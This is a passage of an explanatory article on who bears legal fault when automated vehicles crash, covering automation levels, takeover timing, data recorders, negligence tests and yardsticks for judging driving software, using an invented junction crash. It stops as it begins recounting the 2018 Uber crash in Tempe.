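# Who is at fault when an automated vehicle crashes: liability, ethical decision rules and shared road infrastructure

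## Background on automated vehicles, legal responsibility and shared roads

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. Simple forms, such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, are common in ordinary cars, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in the United States and China. Traffic law developed around human drivers. If a driver carelessly hurt someone, the driver or an insurer paid. When software does the driving, it is less clear who counts as the driver, whether anybody did wrong and who should pay. The software's designers also have to decide in advance how to weigh one person's risk against another's.

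A related debate concerns shared road infrastructure. Vehicles from different makers and countries could use the same equipment, data and road space, but a common argument is that unsettled liability and differing national laws prevent this.

### Levels of automation

The usual scale for driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering standards body SAE International first issued in 2014. It runs from 0 to 5, according to how much of the driving the vehicle does and what is left to a person. Most of the examples below come from two legal guides, *Global Guide to Autonomous Vehicles* (Tanenblatt, Dorman and colleagues, 2026) and *Who Is Liable in a Self-Driving Car Crash?* from the US legal publisher Nolo (updated July 2025).

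| Level | What the vehicle does | What is left to a person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help | All of the driving | Lane departure warning |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The rest of the driving | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watching the road and stepping in | Tesla's Autopilot |
| 3 | Drives, under limited conditions | Resuming driving on request | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in a traffic jam |
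| 4 | Drives, under limited conditions | Nothing while the system is driving | A driverless taxi that stays inside a set area |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions | Nothing | A driverless taxi that could go anywhere; none is in service |

The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most in law. A level 2 car may steer itself for an hour, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver and has to watch the road. For that reason, according to *Which judicial and ethical issues are involved in self-driving vehicles?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, the driver and not the producer is usually liable for a crash in a partly automated car. From level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while switched on, without a person watching the road. SAE International points out that avoiding collisions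 is then part of the driving task the system performs. At lower levels, features such as automatic emergency braking are extras that do not change the level.

The scale describes how driving tasks are divided between the human and the vehicle, not how well either drives, so a level 4 system that drives badly is still level 4. SAE International discourages the word "self-driving", but BSI (2023), the British standards body, keeps it in its vocabulary because it is the term the public understands best. BSI also records a condition that the law reform commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland added in 2022, which is that the vehicle must drive safely and legally even if nobody is monitoring it. This makes driving quality part of the definition.

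Level 3 and 4 systems work only in the operating conditions for which they were designed, including particular roads, speeds and weather. Engineers call these conditions the "operational design domain". According to Nolo (2025), for example, Drive Pilot worked in heavy traffic at up to 40 miles per hour, on some models in California and Nevada. When a level 3 car nears the edge of its operating conditions, or something breaks, it issues a takeover request, a signal telling the person in the driver's seat to resume driving. A level 4 car has to bring itself to a safe stop or some other low-risk state, because there may be no one able to respond. Carmakers call this a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the code of practice for automated driving from EUCAR (2022), the European carmakers' research association, has a chapter on it.

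### Where driverless services run at the end of 2026

Most driverless services are level 4 taxis. In the United States, Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in early September 2026, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It opened in Las Vegas on 15 September (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). By 14 October, according to Waymo, anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could hail a car without first joining a list (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). State data show that the company provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

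Las Vegas has become the most crowded robotaxi market. Motional, majority-owned by the carmaker Hyundai, began driverless rides there through the Uber app on 2 December (Broderick, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, 2026). It competes with Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas*, 2026).

In China, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and ran driverless services in several cities, according to its quarterly results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Huxiu's Chinese business report *小马智行* (2026) said that Baidu's Apollo Go covered 30 cities in October and that WeRide, another Chinese operator, had more than 1,800 vehicles in July.

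Automated vehicle services in Europe are mostly trials and plans. Pony.ai began carrying invited passengers without a driver in Zagreb in September. Waymo planned to start commercial service in London that month, but in mid-September it still had no permit. Euronews' *From Madrid to Zagreb, Europe's autonomous vehicles are multiplying* (2026) nevertheless described a wave of approvals across the European Union, including one for driverless lorries to run between the warehouses of the supermarket chain Lidl.

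These services do crash, though less often than people do. Waymo found that over 270 million driverless miles, through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so it doesn't show who was to blame.

### What engineers mean by a self-aware vehicle

A vehicle with no human to fall back on has to detect its own problems. Engineers call a vehicle that can do this "self-aware". *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) defines such a vehicle as one that monitors its internal state as well as its surroundings, and relates its current performance to its own limits.

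One example is an unmanned truck that follows road workers along the hard shoulder of a German motorway, at no more than 10 km/h, to shield them from traffic. Because it could drift left into the moving lanes, the engineers required it to stay at least 0.28 metres from the lane marking, which means its steering control may overshoot by at most 0.28 metres. Software can check the steering against this limit while the truck is moving, and a poor result lowers the rating of every ability that depends on steering.

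If something goes wrong, the truck can stop, which is safe because it is slow and works in a small area. Nolte and colleagues add that it is hard to define a safe state for every situation when a vehicle has a wider range of functions. For example, stopping may not be safe for a taxi halfway across a junction.

City driving is also harder to monitor. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, consider the probability that a car's perception software misses a pedestrian on a crossing. The car cannot measure this directly, because it would have to know about people it has failed to detect. Engineers can instead run several versions of the recognition model and see how far the outputs disagree, and track conditions known to affect perception, such as the time of day, the weather and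 the car's speed. These substitutes can be wrong, so a self-aware vehicle may still miss a pedestrian without any sign of trouble in its own readings. Zoox uses a similar "robot monitor" to assess the health of the vehicle's hardware and software, and Waymo applies comparable principles.

A self-aware vehicle in this sense is a machine with thorough gauges and rules for acting on them. The definition does not require it to be conscious, to feel anything or to understand what a collision means for the person it hits. The gauges matter in law because they leave records, and Nolo advises people injured in such crashes to obtain the sensor data, camera footage and system logs.

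### Basic legal terms

In law, *fault* is a breach of a duty to take care, or another act, for which a person or company can be blamed. Engineers also use the word for a technical defect, such as a broken sensor, so a car can have a fault without anybody being legally at fault.

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm or to bear a penalty. It often follows from fault, but either can exist without the other. A driver who looks at a phone but hits nobody is at fault and owes no damages, while some laws make a person pay for harm that no amount of care would have prevented.

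*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care the law requires. It is the usual basis of claims against human drivers.

*Strict liability* is liability for harm whether or not anyone was careless. The injured person still has to show that the thing or activity in question caused the harm.

*Product liability* is a producer's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product, including its software. The defect may lie in the design (a badly placed sensor), in the manufacture of one particular car, or in the instructions and warnings.

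Nolo gives an example that covers both negligence and product liability. Chris is using his phone at the wheel of a level 3 car and ignores a request to take over. If somebody is hurt, the injured person can sue Chris for negligence. If instead the system failed to alert him in time, liability probably shifts to the maker of the car or of the driving system, even though the crash may look the same to a bystander.

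### Who may be drawn into a crash

An ordinary collision involves the drivers and their insurers. A collision with an automated vehicle may involve any of the following:

- The user, who switched on the system or is riding in the car. At level 3 the user has to respond to a takeover request. A passenger in a level 4 taxi has no such task.
- The keeper, the person or company that runs the vehicle on its own account, often the owner.
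- The maker of the vehicle.
- The software supplier, if the driving system comes from another company.
- The fleet operator, which runs the taxis or lorries day to day and may be answerable for poor maintenance or a late software update.
- The remote assistant, a person at a distance who monitors the vehicle or helps it when it gets stuck. Distance adds delay. Remote monitoring over 5G in an Australian trial had a lag of about 150 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about two metres.
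- The insurer, which may pay the injured person first and then try to recover the money from one of the others.
- The road authority, which looks after the road and its signals.

Other road users can also be liable. For example, a human driver who runs into the back of a robotaxi is liable in the usual way.

One company may fill several of these roles, or several companies may share one ride. A passenger who orders a Motional taxi through Uber in Las Vegas rides in a Hyundai car driven by Motional's system. According to Nolo, a ride-hailing company in Uber's position could also be liable. Lawmakers need a way to identify a responsible party in such a chain. According to Tanenblatt and colleagues, Australia's planned law will look at influence over safety-critical decisions, and software suppliers, fleet operators and remote monitoring firms will each have to work out whether they have enough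 of it.

### Shared road infrastructure

Shared road infrastructure is the equipment, data and road space that vehicles from different makers and countries use in common. The idea is older than the robotaxi. *Definition of necessary vehicle and infrastructure systems for Automated Driving*, a study for the European Commission by van Schijndel-de Nooij, Krosse and colleagues, addressed it in 2011.

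Much shared road infrastructure relies on V2X, radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, the road or people nearby. A roadside unit is a roadside device that exchanges V2X messages with vehicles. Roadside units are useful mainly because they can report things that a car's own sensors cannot yet detect. Tanenblatt and colleagues describe Australian trials in which roadside units, communicating over 4G and 5G, allowed hazards to be identified from at least 35 metres away, compared with 11 metres using the car's own laser scanner. At 50 km/h a car covers 11 metres in 0.8 seconds and 35 metres in 2.5 seconds, so the difference could decide whether the car has time to brake.

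Traffic signals can also broadcast their current colour by radio, and perhaps the time until it changes, so that a car does not have to read the colour by camera alone. In Europe, services in which vehicles and roads exchange safety messages are called cooperative intelligent transport systems, or C-ITS. Their value depends on how many vehicles take part. In the Ipswich Connected Vehicle Pilot in Queensland, researchers found that the services they examined could cut crashes with deaths or serious injuries by 13 to 20 percent if every vehicle had the equipment.

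Digital maps and traffic rules are the data part of shared road infrastructure. A map can give the position of each lane, and a road authority can publish speed limits, closures and turning bans in a form that software reads directly. *Autonomous Driving*, an overview by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, treats digital maps and satellite positioning as additions to the car's cameras, radar and laser scanners. A map that one company makes for its own cars does the same technical job but is not shared infrastructure. For example, AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported that Waymo would begin by mapping the streets itself, with specialists at the wheel.

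The remaining parts, reserved lanes and cross-border test corridors, are physical road space. Reserved lanes keep automated vehicles apart from some or all other traffic. Cross-border test corridors are roads that run from one country into another, where companies and authorities test vehicles together with the radio services and rule data described above.

### The junction crash

The following crash is invented. Because its facts stay fixed, we can directly compare different laws and ways of programming a car.

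A driverless car approaches a junction at 50 km/h at dusk. A parked van hides a pedestrian from the car, which brakes late and injures her. Her injuries cost 400,000 euros.

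## Who was driving when the crash happened

In an ordinary car, the person who steers and brakes is the driver. Once an automated driving system can do both, the law needs a more exact definition of control. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines it as control of the vehicle's motion. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to step in immediately.

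A person can sit in the driver's seat without controlling the car. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), has a separate term, "user-in-charge", for someone who is in the car and able to take control but is not doing so. A user-in-charge who climbs into the back while the system is on keeps the legal duties of the role.

Owning the car does not give someone control of it either, since the owner may not be in it. The owner may still have to pay as its keeper, but for reasons unrelated to who was driving.

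A person can be to blame for switching the system on, even if they do not control the car afterwards. In Britain, for example, it is an offence to use an automated car in a dangerous state if a careful user would have noticed the danger when switching the system on.

At level 2 automation, the person behind the wheel has to watch the road and remains the driver. A test driver monitoring a prototype, as in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018, has a similar duty. At level 4, the system does not rely on a person to take over. It is hardest to say who was driving at level 3, because control can pass between the system and the person seconds before a crash.

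### From takeover request to handover

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets detailed rules for the handover in systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. It applies only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. It also sets out a sequence of steps for when the person doesn't respond to a takeover request.

| Time | What the system must do | Who controls the car |
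|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Drive, and check that the person is belted in and available | The system |
| 0 seconds | Issue the request by light and by sound or vibration, shut off films and games on the car's screens, and keep driving | The system |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthen the warning, with vibration if the car is moving | The system |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends with the car at a standstill | The system |

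After a severe failure, the system can skip the ten-second wait. The person can take over at any stage, usually by steering, or by holding the wheel while the system confirms that they are looking at the road or the mirrors.

Sometimes it is less clear who is driving. A person who brakes hard without holding the wheel takes over the speed while the system keeps steering, so the two briefly share the driving. A person may also briefly hold the wheel without controlling the car. This can happen because the system may delay the handover until the danger of an imminent collision has passed, or may weaken or ignore input that would itself cause a collision.

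Someone who falls asleep could be unavailable for about 45 seconds before the takeover period starts. The system may take up to 30 seconds to detect that a person is unavailable, and may then sound a warning for another 15 seconds before it issues a takeover request.

Responsibility need not pass to the person at the same moment as control. The system is still driving during the takeover period, so bad driving then suggests the maker is at fault. A person who has not responded when the period ends has failed at the one task that level 3 leaves them, even though the system is still moving the car. British law then removes their protection from prosecution, unless the car fails to deal safely with the lack of a response. Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles*, a law firm's note on US law, says both the maker and the person may face claims if the request comes too late or the person does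 not respond.

A person who takes over may do so too late for anyone to prevent a crash. It would be unfair to hold them fully responsible as soon as they touch the wheel, but there is no obvious moment when they have had a fair chance to respond. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does not set a takeover period in seconds, but calls for one long enough for the person to prepare to take control and then take it.

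### How long people take to resume driving

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the takeover request to the person's first deliberate steering or braking. Most of the evidence predates 2025 and comes from driving simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. The largest older analysis it describes, from 2019, covered 520 cases and found an average of 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most people respond fairly quickly and a minority take far longer, so a takeover period based on the average would be too short for many drivers.

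Drivers take longer to take over from the automation in dense traffic. In a 2016 experiment at 120 km/h, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation changed these times only slightly. A 2018 experiment found that older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 for younger ones, though the 2016 experiment found no clear difference by age. Takeover times also depend on urgency, and they ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in a 2017 study of non-urgent takeovers.

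Takeover times in real cars have differed from those in simulators, averaging 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Test drivers watching for trouble would probably be quicker than a customer watching a film.

Experimenters have also varied the warning time, the time between the request and the hazard. Seven seconds is a common choice, and *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, still used it. Liang and colleagues list three experiments from 2020 to 2022 that compared four seconds with seven or eight, and the researchers in all three recommended the longer time. In two of the experiments, people given four seconds took over after 2.28 and 1.75 seconds on average, so the typical participant responded in time, but people in a hurry tend to brake or swerve badly.

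The newest level 3 experiment only weakly supports this distinction between speed and safety. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people sat through 20 minutes of monotonous simulated driving before a takeover request, sometimes with a peppermint scent to rouse them. Technical problems left only 33 of 54 trials usable, and the results for speed, safety and comfort did not agree with one another. The researchers treat the results as a source of hypotheses.

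Stronger evidence comes from real roads, although only at level 2. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. They analysed 2,031 in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. For each, they calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the takeover.

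These gaps were already closing before the handover, so it did not necessarily cause the narrowing. The drivers were supposed to be watching the road and mostly chose when to step in. A level 3 user who has just looked up from a screen would find taking over harder. Even for attentive drivers, the danger can last more than a second after the legal handover.

### A takeover request four seconds before impact

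Suppose the car in the junction crash has a person in the driver's seat and issues a takeover request four seconds before it hits the pedestrian. Everything else stays the same. At a steady 50 km/h, the car is about 56 metres from her when the request sounds. Hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, would stop it in about 12 metres, so the person has about 3.1 seconds to start braking.

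A driver who took 2.72 seconds would stop with almost six metres to spare. A driver who took 3.52 seconds, like the young drivers in dense traffic, would hit the pedestrian at about 33 km/h. Both calculations are optimistic, because the parked van hides the pedestrian from the driver as well as from the car, so a driver who knows they have to take over may not yet know they have to brake.

If the person does nothing, the system is still driving at the moment of impact. The UN regulation is a useful comparison, although it does not cover junctions with pedestrians. It would have required the system to keep driving for at least another six seconds, and to brake for an imminent collision whether or not a takeover request was active. The pedestrian would have a good argument that the maker allowed too little time. The person in the vehicle may also have been careless, for example by falling asleep,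 but to hold them liable the pedestrian would normally have to show that an alert person would have avoided her. The figures above leave that in doubt.

If the person takes the wheel after 3.5 seconds, they control the car for its last seven metres. They are the driver at the moment of impact but could have done almost nothing to prevent it. If they instead took over after one second and pressed the accelerator by mistake, their own driving would be a cause of the injury, and the late request would be at most a second cause.

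The reason for the takeover request also matters. Under the UN regulation, a request prompted by a foreseeable event, such as dusk, must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds. If the fading light took the car outside its operating conditions, the request should have come much earlier. If a camera failed without warning four seconds before impact, the maker could hardly have given more notice, but it would still have to explain why the car could not brake by itself.

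### What driving-data recorders can prove

Establishing who was driving depends largely on records. Under the UN regulation, a car must have a recorder that logs when the system switched on or off, issued a takeover request, began an emergency manoeuvre, suppressed a driver's input or detected a collision. Each entry has a date, a time and, where relevant, a reason, such as "system failure" or "driver unavailable". Investigators must also be able to identify the software version. The data must survive a crash of a set severity and remain readable if the car loses power. This recorder is separate from the ordinary event data recorder, which stores data such as speed and braking around a crash.

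In the junction crash, such a log could show that the system was on, that it issued a request, and whether the person took over before the impact. It would be less reliable on how many seconds passed between the request and the impact, because each recorded time is accurate only to within one second. If the two errors were independent, a recorded gap of four seconds could be anywhere from two to six. Most people would have a chance to stop in six seconds, but almost nobody would in two. Data from the event data recorder might narrow the range.

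The required log also contains no pictures and no list of what the system detected. It can't show whether the sensors picked up the pedestrian, what the person in the driver's seat was looking at, or whether the request should have come sooner. Makers may store much more, including video, but an injured person may then depend on the maker to hand it over. Each country sets its own rules on access, and the log overwrites old entries when its memory is full.

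Gaps in the record can also hurt the user. In Britain, a criminal defendant who relies on the statutory protection has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the takeover period had not ended. Without the log, they might have little evidence beyond their own testimony.

### How people divide the blame

Judges and juries also bring intuitions about blame. Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and several co-authors (2020) ran five studies in which people read about an invented crash that killed a pedestrian and rated how much the human and the machine were to blame, on a scale up to 100. In cars where the human and the machine shared control, one drove and the other was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake.

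When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants put more blame on the one that made it, but when both did, they blamed the human more. In the first study, with 786 people, the difference was about 17 points. Participants also blamed the machine less when it shared control with a human. In the second study, they gave a fully automated car 75.6 points of blame for driving into the pedestrian, but 59.5 for the same mistake when a human had been standing by and failed to correct it.

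The effect went in the same direction in all five studies, but its size varied. It was 3.6 points when the drivers faced a choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, 10.7 in the fourth study, and only 2.6 in the largest, which had 2,000 participants. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient on defective software and suggest that national safety rules may therefore be needed. That worry is reasonable, but the smaller gaps make it hard to predict how much a real verdict would change. In the 2025 Benavides case, a Florida jury assigned more responsibility to the driver than to Tesla, but it still found against the company, and this was only one case with its own evidence.

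The human on standby in these studies had to monitor the machine, which is closer to level 2 than to level 3. People may be more forgiving of a driver if the carmaker had said it was fine to look away. But a short news report on the junction crash saying that "the driver ignored a warning" would sound damning, even if the warning had lasted only four seconds.

### Why carmakers have withdrawn level 3 systems

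Greenberg Traurig also reports that some carmakers have retreated from level 3 "precisely because of this liability risk". The firm doesn't name them or give evidence, and the companies have publicly given other reasons.

Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its refreshed S-Class. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to cost and limited benefit to customers. In the United States, drivers paid for the hardware plus $2,500 a year for a system that worked only at low speed and in clear daylight.

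BMW followed with its Personal Pilot, which worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), the company apparently agreed with Mercedes that the technology was expensive and useful in few situations. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that there was not enough demand to make level 3 profitable (S&P Global, 2026). S&P Global also reported that Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, shelved its system in 2025 because of cost, complicated validation and limited consumer interest.

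Companies have little reason to say publicly that they fear lawsuits, so these statements don't rule out liability as a factor. It may have added to the cost of validation or led to the cautious operating conditions that made the systems unattractive. BMW and Mercedes are now concentrating on advanced level 2 systems, which leave the driver responsible. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), an analyst's note, argues that demand and profit are not the full explanation and that BMW's handover problem was "managed rather than solved".

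But the same note describes BMW as turning towards level 4, where there is no user to share the blame. A company that left level 3 mainly because of liability would be unlikely to do that. High prices and limited usefulness explain the withdrawals well enough, and liability is at most a contributing cause.

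## When a crash is somebody's fault

A careful driver can still hit someone, and a driverless car can hit someone because a company was careless months earlier, so knowing who was driving does not settle whether anyone was at fault. The usual way to establish fault in a civil court is a negligence claim, which CALI's *Introduction to Negligence*, a US casebook, divides into duty, breach, causation and damages.

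### The steps of a negligence claim

The injured person first has to show that the other side owed her a duty of care, which is rarely disputed in road cases. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on translating British junction rules into computer logic, describes a driver's duty towards pedestrians as asymmetrical, with the driver expected to anticipate what they might do. A company that puts a driverless car on a public road could hardly argue that it owes pedestrians no duty of care.

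She then has to show a breach of that duty. Under a classic English definition from 1856, this means failing to do what a reasonable person would do, or doing what a prudent and reasonable person would not. The same standard applies to nervous or inexperienced drivers.

Carelessness is harder to prove when software was driving. The pedestrian has no human driver to sue, and she can't sue the car, because the law treats AI as property (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Operational Agency*). She has to show that a company was careless. She can look at the company's earlier conduct, for example whether engineers knew that the car reacted slowly to people stepping out from behind vans and released it anyway, but that takes internal documents and expert witnesses. Or she can compare the car's driving with a human's and blame the maker if the car drove worse.

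In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen favour comparing the computer's driving with a human driver's, because this is cheaper and faster in everyday cases. In their example, a car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its owner sleeps in a reclining seat that the maker advertised for napping. A human driver who did this would normally be negligent simply for breaking a traffic law. Koopman and Widen want the same rule to apply to the computer, with the maker held responsible, but they describe the law as unsettled.

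The breach must also have caused the injury. Suppose the pedestrian in the junction crash comes into view 18 metres ahead and the car starts to brake one second later. If it brakes at the same rate as in the earlier calculations, it hits her at about 41 km/h. Had it reacted in 0.3 seconds, it would have stopped just short of her, so the slow reaction caused the injury. If she had come into view only 10 metres ahead, even an instant reaction would not have stopped the car in time. The maker would then be liable only for the extra harm from a faster impact, which is much harder to prove.

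Finally, there must be damage, in this case 400,000 euros. If the pedestrian was careless too, many courts reduce the award in proportion to the pedestrian's share of the fault. Koopman and Widen note that in some US states a claimant who is at least half to blame receives nothing, and in a few states a claimant with any fault at all receives nothing.

### The cost-benefit test of care

The best-known test of how much care is enough comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the attendant of the *Anna C*, moored in New York harbour with a cargo of flour, went ashore for the night and stayed away. The next afternoon the barge broke loose while a tug was working nearby, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in it. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank. Hand (1947), the judge in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, held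 that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Learned Hand reasoned that the duty to take a precaution depends on its burden (B), the probability of harm (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out a precaution is a breach if

B < P × L.

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, defines P as the amount by which a precaution lowers the probability of harm.

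Suppose the maker could have programmed the car in the junction crash to slow from 50 to 30 km/h beside vans parked near junctions. Slowing down cuts the chance of hitting a hidden pedestrian from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 20 million per van passed, a drop of 1 in 5 million. If each such collision causes a loss of 400,000 euros, this saves an average of 8 cents per van. It also delays a passenger by about three seconds, which is worth roughly 2 cents at 20 euros an hour. Since the saving exceeds the value of the lost time, the maker should have programmed the car to slow down. If hidden pedestrians were ten times rarer, the saving would be 0.8 cents and the maker could reasonably have left the speed at 50 km/h.

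A maker decides this once for a whole fleet. Over 100 million passes, the slower setting would prevent 20 such crashes, saving 8 million euros, and cost about 1.7 million in passengers' time. That would justify spending up to 6 million euros on the engineering. Nobody would expect a single driver to spend that much, so a maker can owe far more care than a driver under the same formula.

The obvious objection is that a court can estimate the value of three seconds but can only guess the chance that somebody is standing behind a particular van, and different guesses reverse the result. Because liability is all or nothing, a small error in that guess can change what the maker owes from zero to 400,000 euros.

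Weil's deeper objection applies even when a court gets the numbers right. A company that passes the test pays nothing, so the people it injures bear the cost of risks that were not worth removing. The company then has no financial reason to consider those injuries when it decides how much to drive. A robotaxi operator whose empty cars cruise carefully would add to the danger on the street and owe nothing for it. Weil counts this in favour of strict liability, though he also wants victims to keep an incentive to take care.

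Some judges also reject weighing the risk of an accident against the burden of preventing it. In *Bolton v Stone*, an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside her home, Lord Reid thought that the difficulty of taking precautions should not count if the risk was substantial.

### Which driver to compare the car with

The formula weighs precautions that somebody has already thought of. A comparison with another driver can show which precautions were realistic, but people disagree about which driver to use.

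One possible standard is a careful human driver. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the British government has to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer overall. It cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved these principles. Its draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June 2026, sets the standard level with careful and competent drivers, not above them. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

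The draft turns the phrase into ten principles, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to road and weather conditions, and not disproportionately increasing the risk to any one group of road users. The government rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It argued that the first British fleets would be too small to produce meaningful statistics and that some police collision records were unreliable.

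The "careful and competent" test is for approving vehicles, not for awarding damages. The government suggests that regulators could also use it to judge driving after a crash. Lawyers will probably cite it in court too, because it is close to the reasonable driver standard in negligence law.

A driver can be attentive without being careful. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes Waymo's model of a human who is never tired and always watching the road. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Koopman thinks the important question is whether the car should have been going that fast during a chaotic school drop-off.

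A stricter standard would compare the vehicle with the best automated driving system available. Makers can copy good software to every car they run, so when one company's cars avoid a kind of crash, others can reasonably try to match them. Comparing automated vehicles only with human drivers would also excuse them for crashes that other automated vehicles easily prevent.

The most lenient option is to judge fault by the fleet's safety record. If a company's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, as Waymo's figures indicate, the company could argue that releasing them was reasonable and that a single crash doesn't change this. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a similar view of licensing in 2017, making a net reduction in harm a condition of approval.

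The standards lead to different conclusions about the junction crash. The comparison below assumes that the pedestrian comes into view 18 metres ahead, and that humans react in one second and the best system in 0.3 seconds.

| Yardstick | What happens at the junction | Is the maker at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive human driver | Drives at 50 km/h and hits her at 41 km/h | No |
| Careful and competent human driver | Slows to 30 km/h because of the van and stops with 5 metres to spare | Yes, for driving too fast |
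| Best available system | Drives at 50 km/h and stops with almost 2 metres to spare | Yes, for reacting too slowly |
| Fleet's statistical record | The comparison ignores the individual crash | No, if the fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do |

If a person came into view only 10 metres ahead, the best system would hit them at 36 km/h and the careful human driver would hit them at 24 km/h. When a driver can't see far, slowing down in advance helps more than quick reactions do.

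### Objections to each yardstick

The careful human driver is a vague standard. Participants in the British government's workshops often found the phrase ambiguous, and people can disagree in good faith about whether a careful driver slows down for every parked van. Others find the standard too low for a machine that never gets tired. In an earlier British consultation, 56% of respondents supported "competent and careful" and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious standard. Software also makes mistakes that no human would make, such as failing to recognise a person in plain view, and the comparison with a human driver works well for these. But it excuses too much when the software fails to avoid a crash that no human could have avoided and better software could have done more.

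If courts judged every system against the best one, every company except the leader would be negligent in some crashes, even companies whose cars were much safer than human drivers. That could discourage smaller makers and keep human drivers on the road for longer. The best system is also hard to identify, since one may be better at night and another at junctions. Industry respondents told the British government that nobody had defined or could measure a standard above that of a careful and competent driver. A court can avoid much of this difficulty by asking about one precaution at a time, such as whether a faster detection method was available at a reasonable price, which means applying Hand's formula again.

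Koopman and Widen's main objection to the statistical record is that overall safety does not determine fault in a particular crash. A driver with 40 years of safe driving is still liable for running a red light, and saving a thousand lives does not earn anyone "a coupon for one free homicide". Crashes that other people avoided do not help the injured pedestrian. A fleet can also reduce total injuries while increasing them for one group, such as cyclists or road workers.

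They also doubt the safety figures. A new robotaxi in good weather is not comparable with the average car, which is 12 years old, and the most dangerous type of road in Pennsylvania has about five times the death rate of the safest. When they wrote, robotaxi companies had driven perhaps one to three million miles each, far too few to judge their safety. Waymo has since passed 270 million miles, enough for firm conclusions about injuries. Deaths are still rare over that distance, since human drivers in the United States would cause only three or four.

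The statistics are relevant to deciding whether to allow a fleet on the road. In a negligence claim, they serve better as evidence of how likely a certain type of crash was, which is the P in Hand's formula, than as a defence.

### Uber's crash in Tempe, 2018

Criminal cases require more serious fault. For a charge such as negligent homicide, US prosecutors usually have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant departed grossly from reasonable care. Two crashes show how hard it is to apply this standard to companies.

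At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to monitor the system and take over if necessary, was in the driver's seat.

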